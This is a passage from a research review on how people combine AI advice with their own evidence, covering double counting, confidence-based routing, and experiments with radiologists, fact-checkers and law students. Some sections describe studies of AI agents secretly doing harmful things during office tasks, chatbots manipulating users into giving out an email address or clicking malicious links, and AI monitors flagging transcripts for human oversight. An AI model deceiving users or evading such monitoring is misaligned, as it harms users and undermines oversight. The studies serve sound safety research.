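When the two clues disagree, the examination outweighs the test by 0.5. The doctor therefore follows the examination and gets 82 patients right, which is the best anyone could do with these clues.

The hospital then buys software that reads only the test. It gives every diagnosis 73% confidence and is right 73% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. A doctor who takes its prediction as new evidence adds another 1.0 on the side of the test, which now outweighs the examination by 2.0 to 1.5. Whenever the test and the examination disagree, the doctor sides with the test, losing 22 correct diagnoses per 100 patients and gaining 13. Accuracy falls from 82% to 73%. The software's scores are also human-aligned, so alignment does not prevent this loss.

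If the software had instead read a blood sample the doctor had not seen, also worth 1.0 and independent of the other clues, the doctor would have been right to add its prediction. The doctor would overrule the examination only when the test and the software both contradicted it, and accuracy would rise to about 86%.

Good's proof that free information cannot hurt still holds for a doctor who knows what evidence the software uses. That doctor would ignore the software that uses only the test, and stay at 82%.

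Double counting also makes people too confident. When the examination and the test agree, the doctor should be 92% sure. Counting the test again raises that to 97%. The effect can be much larger for rare diseases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags, it is 83.1%. But if the doctor and the AI were both reacting to the same mark on the same X-ray, and so always flagged the same people, the second flag would add no information. A doctor who counted both would put the chance of disease at 83% when it was really 6.5%, and might begin treatment.

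### The value of advice and the cost of misusing it

Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI advice into a benefit and a cost:

reduction in expected loss = v(A | H) − E[L(δ*, δ̂)]

H is the person's information and A is the AI's. The first term, the marginal value of the AI's information, is how much a perfect reasoner who already had H would gain from also seeing A, and it is never negative. The second term, the behavioural penalty, is the average distance between the perfect reasoner's decision δ* and the person's decision δ̂. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value. The equation holds for squared error and some other ways of scoring estimates and probabilities, but not for a count of right answers.

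To calculate the two terms, Amin and colleagues assume that the person is estimating a number, such as a patient's blood loss. There are many small clues to this number, all equally informative, with independent and normally distributed errors. The person and the AI each average some of these clues. Information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

The strength of each source is its precision, or one divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's, and let T be the sum of all three. A person who neglects the overlap gives each source a weight in proportion to its precision, which would be right if no clues were shared. The expected squared error is then

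1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first part is the error the person would have if all the evidence were separate, and the second part is the error added by the overlap. The person alone has an expected error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone has an expected error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

Comparing these expressions shows that advice from a very weak AI helps if λ is below one-half and hurts if it is above. When λ is above one-half, the advice starts to help only once τ_A exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). The table shows who makes the smallest errors as the AI improves, for a case in which τ₀ and τ_H are both 1:

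| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | τ_A below 1.55 | τ_A above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | τ_A below 0.68 | τ_A from 0.68 to 1.10 | τ_A above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | τ_A below 1 | Never | τ_A above 1 |

With low overlap, even a weak AI helps, because most of its evidence is new. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. High overlap begins at λ = ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 0.75 here. Beyond that point, the person with advice is never the best choice, so the person should decide alone until the AI is more accurate, and then the AI should decide alone.

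In all three patterns, a good enough AI eventually does better without the person. A perfect reasoner would never make the AI's advice worse, so this result comes entirely from double counting. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually do better than people working with AI if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. But that also requires the AI to keep finding new evidence. In the low-overlap case, it needs evidence about one and a half times as strong as the person's. An AI that can read only X-rays may never reach that level if much of what matters is in the patient's history.

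The model also treats overlap as a fixed feature of each field. If an AI improves by drawing more clues at random from the same pool, the share of its clues that people already have stays about the same. A new kind of data would change that share. So would training an AI specifically to predict what people miss, which Amin and colleagues recommend.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how professionals combine an AI's predictions with their own reading of the same image. They first released the study in June 2023 and last revised it in August 2026.

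The 227 radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most of the radiologists worked through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The researchers always showed them the X-ray and varied whether to add the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information, while the history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

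For each condition, the AI displayed a probability that the patient had it, and the radiologists gave their own estimate. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or central chest. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest specialists and treated the average as the right answer.

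In one version of the experiment, 159 radiologists saw each patient once. In another, 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before seeing a patient again. The remaining 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then with it. The repeated readings let the researchers compare each radiologist's assessments of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

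The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its predictions reduced the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by about 18%. But their average error, the distance between their probability and the right answer (0 or 1), hardly changed. It was 0.226 with the X-ray alone, and the AI's predictions changed it by 0.003, less than the margin of error. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced the error by about 4%. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

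The average combines opposite effects. Radiologists did better when the AI gave a condition less than a 20% chance, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

The average result depends somewhat on what counts as the right answer. The AI's predictions seemed slightly harmful when the researchers replaced the specialists' verdict with one based on the other participants' readings, and slightly helpful when they used the specialists' average probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

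### Evidence that the radiologists counted the X-ray twice

Agarwal and colleagues then fitted an equation to the repeated readings:

log-odds with AI = b × (evidence in the AI's prediction) + d × (log-odds without AI)

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and "evidence in the AI's prediction" means only what the prediction adds to what the radiologist already knows. The researchers compared this with a version in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. The independent version fitted the data much better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. So the radiologists seem to have given the AI's evidence far too little weight and ignored that some of it came from things they had already seen.

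The second mistake can explain why middling predictions did harm. About 15% of the cases in this analysis had the condition, so a prediction of 40% looks like evidence for it. With the fitted weights, a radiologist who had put the chance at 10% would raise it to about 17%. But the AI's 40% may have come from a faint shadow that the radiologist had already noticed and dismissed for good reason. In that case, the prediction adds nothing new, and the radiologist should stay at 10%.

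Giving good evidence too little weight could not do this by itself. Someone who makes only that mistake adjusts their view in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever they change a decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too.

In 22.5% of readings, the AI's prediction pointed one way on its own but the opposite way given what the radiologist already knew. Double counting should do the most harm in these readings, and seeing the prediction did increase the average error by 0.042, whereas a perfect reasoner would have reduced it by 0.085. In another 25.1% of readings, taking the prediction at face value would have moved the radiologist in the right direction without going too far, and seeing it reduced the error by 0.095. In the rest, it raised the error slightly. Overall, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

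This is good but indirect evidence that radiologists mishandled the overlap. The researchers inferred the mistake from which equation fitted best. They did not vary how much evidence the radiologists and the AI had in common, and the radiologists could always see the X-ray. A similar pattern could arise if some other habit made radiologists treat a middling probability as a warning. The researchers tested one such habit, reporting whichever probability was higher, perhaps out of fear of being sued. That explanation fitted less well, and it cannot account for radiologists lowering their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

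Two later analyses examined which radiologists benefit more from the AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain, while Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately. About 48% of the participants did better with the AI on average, but a hospital could not rely on experience to decide who should use it.

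### Giving each case to one party

Agarwal and colleagues argue that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction, which is a form of confidence-based routing. When the AI was confident, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help, and when it was uncertain, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction.

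They worked out the best policy for diagnosing cloudy areas in the lungs, assuming a radiologist's reading costs $10. If missing a case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists reasoned perfectly and a missed case cost $10,000, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone to save time, and radiologists with access to its predictions would decide the rest.

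The policy is therefore a response to mistakes that training might reduce. It might also change how radiologists read the remaining cases, since they might expect these to be harder if they learned that the AI had removed the easy ones. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers calculated the policy from readings that radiologists had made without routing.

### How distrust limits the damage

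The radiologists' two mistakes partly offset each other. In the flu test example, let β be the weight the doctor gives the software's evidence. The repeated test outweighs the examination only if 1 + β is more than 1.5, so a doctor with a β below 0.5 stays at 82%. But the same doctor also stays at 82% when the software has new evidence, instead of rising to 86%.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a follow-up by the team behind the February model, add this kind of trust to a version for yes-or-no decisions. For a person who ignores overlap completely, they find that accuracy with the AI is

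Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β(β + 2λ)τ_A)) )

Here τ_H and τ_A measure the strength of the person's and the AI's evidence, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. An AI can lower accuracy only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. This means more than half of the AI's evidence must be shared if the person trusts it fully (β = 1), and more than 87% if β is 0.26, which is similar to the radiologists' weight.

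The formula also implies that a person with full trust loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, even if the AI has no new evidence. The loss was nine points in the flu example because there were only two clues, and counting one of them twice changed the decision whenever they disagreed. When evidence consists of many small clues, counting some of them twice changes only the close calls. Large losses from double counting are therefore most likely where one or two strong findings settle a decision.

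Kong and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from a language model. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, although workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28.5% of the weight it deserved. With the stronger model, GPT-4o, they reached 85.1%, while GPT-4o alone would have reached 88.4%. The estimated overlap between the workers' evidence and the AI's was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, so double counting could hardly have affected the results. The data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely, but could not show how far they allowed for it.

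Those overlap figures warrant some caution. One signal the researchers used was how often the AI got each question right over repeated attempts, and they estimated overlap from how this rate varied with workers' confidence across questions. That comes close to measuring whether people and the AI find the same questions hard, rather than whether they use the same evidence.

### Shared evidence and shared errors

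The proposal by Zhang and colleagues concerns which cases the person and the AI get wrong, while the double-counting view concerns what each of them knows. A person and an AI that share more evidence usually also share more mistakes. In the model by Kong and colleagues, the correlation between the person's evidence and the AI's is λ√(τ_A/τ_H), so if their strengths are held fixed, they make more of the same mistakes when they share more clues.

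As measured by error consistency, a person and an AI can make distinct errors even when the person already has all of the AI's evidence. In the flu example, the doctor working alone follows the examination, and the software follows the test. Both are wrong on 5 patients in 100, as expected if their errors are independent, so their error consistency is zero. The software that reads the blood sample would produce the same table of 60, 22, 13 and 5. Yet if the doctor adds each prediction as new evidence, the doctor's accuracy falls to 73% with the software that follows the test and rises to 86% with the software that reads the blood sample.

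A count of errors can therefore overstate what a team could achieve. Going by the table, a doctor who always knew which side to believe would get 95 patients right. But with the software that only repeats the test, the available evidence can't show which side to believe, so the team can get at most 82 right.

A person and an AI can also make the same error when they use different evidence. An unusual form of flu, for example, might cause neither the fever a doctor looks for nor the blood result the software relies on. Both would miss it, and a doctor who took their agreement as independent confirmation would be too sure that the patient did not have flu.

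The two views also predict different results when the person and the AI can add little to each other's judgments. Zhang and colleagues' proposal predicts no gain from the AI's help. The double-counting view predicts that people will do worse than they would alone if the AI is weaker than they are and they trust it enough.

The income experiments cannot settle whether people double count evidence they share with the AI, although the participants and the AI saw nearly the same facts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the AI was more accurate than the participants, so giving it too much weight would probably have raised accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the two were almost equally accurate. Kong and colleagues' model predicts neither gain nor loss when two equally good parties rely on the same evidence, and people who saw the AI's predictions and confidence scores did about as well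 as people alone.

### Observations that would tell them apart

A direct experiment on double counting would give two groups of doctors software with the same accuracy and the same pattern of errors. One group's software would read a medical test the doctors had already seen, and the other's would read one they hadn't. Even perfect reasoners would do better with the new medical test, so a gap between the groups would not be enough to show double counting. The experiment would also need to check whether the first group is less accurate with the software than without it. Shared errors cannot explain such a drop, because the pattern of errors would be the same in both groups.

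Simple deference could also explain the loss of accuracy, since people who follow a weaker AI too often lose accuracy too. To separate the two explanations, a third group could use the first group's software after learning that it had read only the test they had already seen. Double counting would be the likely cause if their accuracy recovered, while deference would be more likely if they kept following the software.

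Researchers could also record doctors' confidence when the examination, the test and the software all agree. In the flu example, double counting would raise that confidence from 92% to 97% without changing any diagnosis, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would not detect the double counting. The proposal about distinct errors gives no reason to expect such a rise.

Radiologists would be good participants for such a test, because hospitals already hold two separate kinds of evidence about each patient, the X-ray and the clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues' AI read the X-ray, which the radiologists could always see. If an AI read only the clinical history, radiologists who had not seen that history could safely count its advice in full.

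## Tests in checking the output of language models

Agarwal and colleagues only calculated what confidence-based routing would do. Other researchers have tried it on a different task, checking the output of language models. People and AI can both do this task, and both make many mistakes. Researchers can also show an AI's verdict and its evidence separately. They can therefore test two disputed points: whether the AI's confidence is low on the cases that people judge better than it does, and whether seeing its verdict makes people disregard what they know.

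### Routing 1,918 sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 1,918 sentences from answers the company's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. A typical sentence states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated the majority view as the truth.

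The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict became its confidence score. The scores ranged from 50% to 100% and were fairly well calibrated.

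The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 crowd workers, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually. A majority vote of the five or six workers who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%.

Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and the workers' vote otherwise. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, significantly higher than the AI's alone. The whole gain came from the 280 sentences that went to people, where the vote was right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. This added about 30 correct answers, or 1.6 percentage points across the full set.

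The published figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 sentences and the workers' vote on about 82%. On the low-confidence sentences, the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower, and the workers' was only 11 points lower. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, people seemed to do worse on the same profiles as the AI.

The 89.3% is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences. However, routing beat the AI at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the result does not depend on that exact threshold.

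Routing also prevents people from catching some mistakes. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them came with confidence above 62%, so no person saw them. In practice people may see far less of an AI's output. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff review about 50 of those. Those monitors look for suspicious behaviour rather than low confidence, but the cases a person considers still depend largely on an automated signal.

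### Ten ways to present the doubtful sentences

The AI was less accurate than people on the 280 sentences, so its help could easily have made people's judgments worse. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 workers each. One group got no help. One saw the AI's web searches and their results, and another also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's verdict, its confidence score, and its reasoning with the evidence behind it. The last group saw a debate, with one complete argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

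Search results with evidence were the only display that significantly improved accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. The table compares that display with one that added the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The 45% follows from the other published figures.

| What workers saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
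| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The workers who saw verdicts and reasoning had the same evidence as the workers who saw evidence alone, but they did about 19 points worse on the sentences the AI got wrong. They could still search the web, and unaided workers got most of these sentences right, so the AI's conclusions seem to have led many people away from an answer they would otherwise have reached. This strongly supports the persuasion view. It also fits the checking view, since a quotation gives people something to check without telling them what to conclude.

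The gain from evidence alone (p = .023) is much less certain than the harm from reasoning and verdicts when the AI was wrong (p < .001). The study compared each of nine displays against no help, so one difference as large as the gain from evidence could arise by chance. Evidence alone was also not significantly better than most of the other displays.

The debate display avoided overreliance but did not improve decisions, with workers reaching 64.9% accuracy. Many workers may have ignored the debate because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides and the debate was twice as long as any other display.

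In a further test, workers could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. With this bonus on offer, unaided workers' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong was 67.1%, up from 61.4% without it. But workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unaided workers on those sentences. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, higher pay had made people accept fewer wrong suggestions. The results may differ because a line through a wall is easy to see once someone looks, while a mistaken summary of several web pages takes work to find.

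### Was the confidence score to blame?

Workers who saw a verdict with a confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided workers on the AI's mistakes (p = .042), while those who saw only the verdict did not. Two effects of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the usual threshold for significance, so these results alone do not show that the score made workers do worse.

A better comparison is between the displays of evidence, reasoning and verdicts with and without the score. Adding the score did not increase the harm. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the loss on the AI's mistakes was 0.64 with the score and 0.77 without it.

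Every group that saw the confidence score also saw a verdict or the AI's reasoning, so the experiment cannot show how a score such as "65% confident" would affect people by itself. The scores also gave people little information, because the AI was unsure about all 280 sentences. Scores could be more useful to someone who sees some answers the AI is confident about and some it doubts.

How a display presents uncertainty can also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking a language model's uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more but did not make them better at finding its errors. A single indication of uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking the uncertainty of the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they treated the markings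 as a substitute for checking.

### Raters with more practice

After the ten-group experiment, Jain and colleagues gathered more ratings from workers who saw search results and evidence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing reached 91.3%, two points more than it had with unaided workers. But people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of evidence from that of practice.

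A later round suggests that practice explains much of the difference. Unaided individuals from the same pool got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. Some had gained experience with this or similar tasks, and some may have seen the same sentences before. With these workers, routing reached 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence, so evidence no longer made a detectable difference.

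The full display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). The same display without scores made no significant difference, though its estimated effect was also negative. This is the study's best evidence against showing the score, but it is indirect because the researchers compared each display with no help and did not compare the two displays directly.

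Raters who are more accurate on their own have more to lose by following an inaccurate AI. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so copying it would help a rater who is right 55% of the time alone but hurt one who is right 74% of the time. A display that helps new staff could therefore become harmful as they learn the job, and a single trial at the start would not reveal this.

### Nine kinds of question

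Xu and colleagues tested whether routing also works on more varied tasks. They gathered 1,886 items from nine collections, including questions about long stories, graduate-level science problems, reasoning puzzles and facts that people could look up. Three of the collections contained transcripts of conversations or computer tasks, and people had to judge whether the AI assistant in each transcript was behaving suspiciously. The researchers set aside one collection because the AI got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing rules and the other 952 to test them.

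The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers took its most common answer, averaged the confidence stated for that answer, and calibrated that average. About 420 crowd workers answered the same questions without help from the researchers' AI. On the test items, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the workers' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time.

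Routing raised accuracy by 0.4 points, to 69.3%. In the best versions, that was four more correct answers out of 952. Three of the four were to questions about facts that people could look up, the task most like the one at Google DeepMind.

The maximum possible gain from routing was much larger, but still modest. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, or about 85 of the 952 if the share was the same there. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, the figure would have been about 15%, so their errors overlapped considerably.

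### When low confidence means a hard question

Overlap only partly explains why routing gained four answers instead of something closer to 85. Routing also requires a signal that distinguishes the questions only people get right. A router improves on the AI only if it sends people more questions that only they get right than questions that only the AI gets right.

Low confidence did mark questions that GPT-5-mini found hard, but people found them hard too. Xu and colleagues looked separately at the test questions on which the AI was least confident within each collection. The table sets the results beside those for the 280 sentences:

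| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI, all items | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People's majority vote, all items | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence items | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People's majority vote, low-confidence items | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Gain from routing over the AI alone | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

In the fact-checking study, people were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. In the study of varied tasks, they were only about as accurate as the AI in such cases, so handing those questions to people brought little benefit.

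On the suspicious transcripts, the AI's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from a mix of all the tasks, the right answer had the higher confidence about 80% of the time. On the transcripts, it did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Recalibration could not help, because even calibrated scores need not separate right answers from wrong ones.

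This was especially harmful because some of the most distinct errors were in these transcripts. In one collection, an AI agent carried out office tasks and sometimes also secretly did something harmful. People and GPT-5-mini disagreed on about 60% of these transcripts. Based on their overall accuracy, people must have been right and the AI wrong on roughly a fifth of them. People tended to notice fraud they might recognise from everyday life, while the AI was better at spotting a wrong payment amount within routine work. In another collection, people noticed when a chatbot was steering the conversation towards getting someone's email address, and the AI noticed suspicious links.

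Both distinct errors and a signal that locates them therefore seem necessary. The 280 sentences had both, but most of the other tasks lacked distinct errors, and the transcripts lacked the signal.

The comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies used different tasks, AIs and workers. Xu and colleagues' routing result is very uncertain. They estimate that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points, hardly more than the 5% chance of falsely detecting a gain if there were none. They had planned for an effect as large as Jain and colleagues' and calculated that they needed about 1,500 items to detect it, but they tested on 952. The 8.9% is much more certain, with a margin of error of about two points.

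The results might also differ with other people or a stronger AI. The workers had no special expertise, and some of the questions would be hard even for a scientist. Some of the public questions may have been in GPT-5-mini's training data. A better model could leave people fewer mistakes to correct, but its confidence scores might also be a better guide to when it is wrong.

### Choosing between two answers

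Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the low-confidence questions. GPT-5-mini wrote its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, and 46 new workers read them before answering. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's accuracy on its own.

Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, workers adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that the display caused overreliance.

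The result is weaker evidence for that than it looks. People did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they had done alone, so there is no evidence here that they gave up knowledge they already had. They may have had little to give up, since fewer than one in five of their unaided answers to those questions were right. The 12-point gap between the two gains could also be due to chance, given the published margins of error.

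For a third group, the AI broke each question into smaller parts and answered the parts it was confident about. People answered the rest, and the AI combined everything into a final answer. This raised the majority vote's accuracy from 45% to 55% on facts that people could look up, where each part could be a separate search. But it failed on all of the suspicious transcripts. In one, a gardening tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link, and the AI produced ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. When an AI decides which parts of a problem need human attention, people can miss things they would otherwise have noticed.

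### Newer models and more distinct errors

Some of the same researchers ran a larger study in July and August 2026, using versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, covers 3,957 items, including possible lies by AI models, unsafe plans and questions about different cultures. The researchers left out many tasks on which AI was already nearly perfect, so the results are weak evidence of how often people can correct current models in general.

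People could contribute more on the remaining tasks. The majority vote of three crowd workers was right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the majority vote was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Routing each item to whichever was right, the vote or Sonnet, would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. People's errors were also less correlated with each model's errors (0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (0.60), so a person gave a more useful second opinion than another AI.

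Routing still failed to make use of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pair. Even when they used the test results to pick the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the AI, whichever was better. That is a demanding standard, because a user would not know in advance which was better at each task.

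Sonnet gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time, and Gemini did so 68% of the time. But routing also depends on whether the people are right, and agreement among the three workers was a weaker guide to that, at 64%. Again, better calibration did not necessarily make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also tried routing questions by their content. They turned the patterns that Xu and colleagues had noticed into written rules, such as sending simple factual searches and signs of social manipulation to people, and had a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, apply the rules to route each question. On average, this was about one point worse than having the same model answer everything, a difference that could be due to chance. It was significantly better on one collection of possible lies and significantly worse on the questions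 about cultures. Patterns that seem obvious after the fact may therefore be of little use on new tasks. Signals from inside another model, Qwen3.5-9B, also helped on some tasks but not consistently.

One group saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without confidence scores. Overall, this group was about as accurate as the unaided group, at 61.7% compared with 62.5%. It was 7.3 points more accurate than the unaided group on the items that Sonnet got right when tested separately, but on the items Sonnet got wrong, it was right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the unaided group.

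The display contained no scores, so scores cannot explain the difference. People also could not see the AI's ranking, so they cannot have been following it. Even so, when the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on one task and 16% on another. The answers the AI ranked highest may also have seemed most convincing to people.

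The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers collected ratings for each display in a separate study and cannot show that they assigned people to displays at random. The version of Sonnet that wrote the candidates could not search the web, which probably explains much of a 26-point fall on one set of factual questions. Jain and colleagues' results are cleaner on this point and go in the same direction.

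Showing people the AI's answers can also undermine routing, which works only if people's opinions differ from the AI's when the AI is wrong. In the 2026 study, people who worked with Gemini on tasks divided into parts reported higher confidence, so the router chose their answers more often. Routing with these people was 0.5 points less accurate than routing with unaided people, though that difference could be due to chance.

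### Law students with quotations to check

Crowd workers may be unusually easy to sway. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested people with more relevant training. When someone does not respond to a debt claim, a court can rule for the company that brought it, but staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training in this work and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI.

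Each case had seven requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. The AI, built on GPT-4.1, gave a verdict on each requirement and a short explanation with quotations or tables from the files. The software checked that each quotation appeared in the documents, and the student could open the page it came from. The student saw no confidence scores.

Students with the AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than students without it and took about a quarter less time. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the AI alone and 94% for students with the AI, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Students with the AI accepted some wrong verdicts on requirements that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

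So people do not always defer to a verdict, at least when they know the rules and can check the answer against a page. The largest improvements were on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, where most of the work is finding the right page. Jain and colleagues' workers also saw quotations alongside the verdicts, but they had to decide whether a few sentences from the web were enough to answer the question, and they saw only cases where the AI was unsure. Worledge and colleagues did not include a group that saw the quotations without the verdicts, so students might have caught even more of the AI's mistakes if they had read the evidence first.
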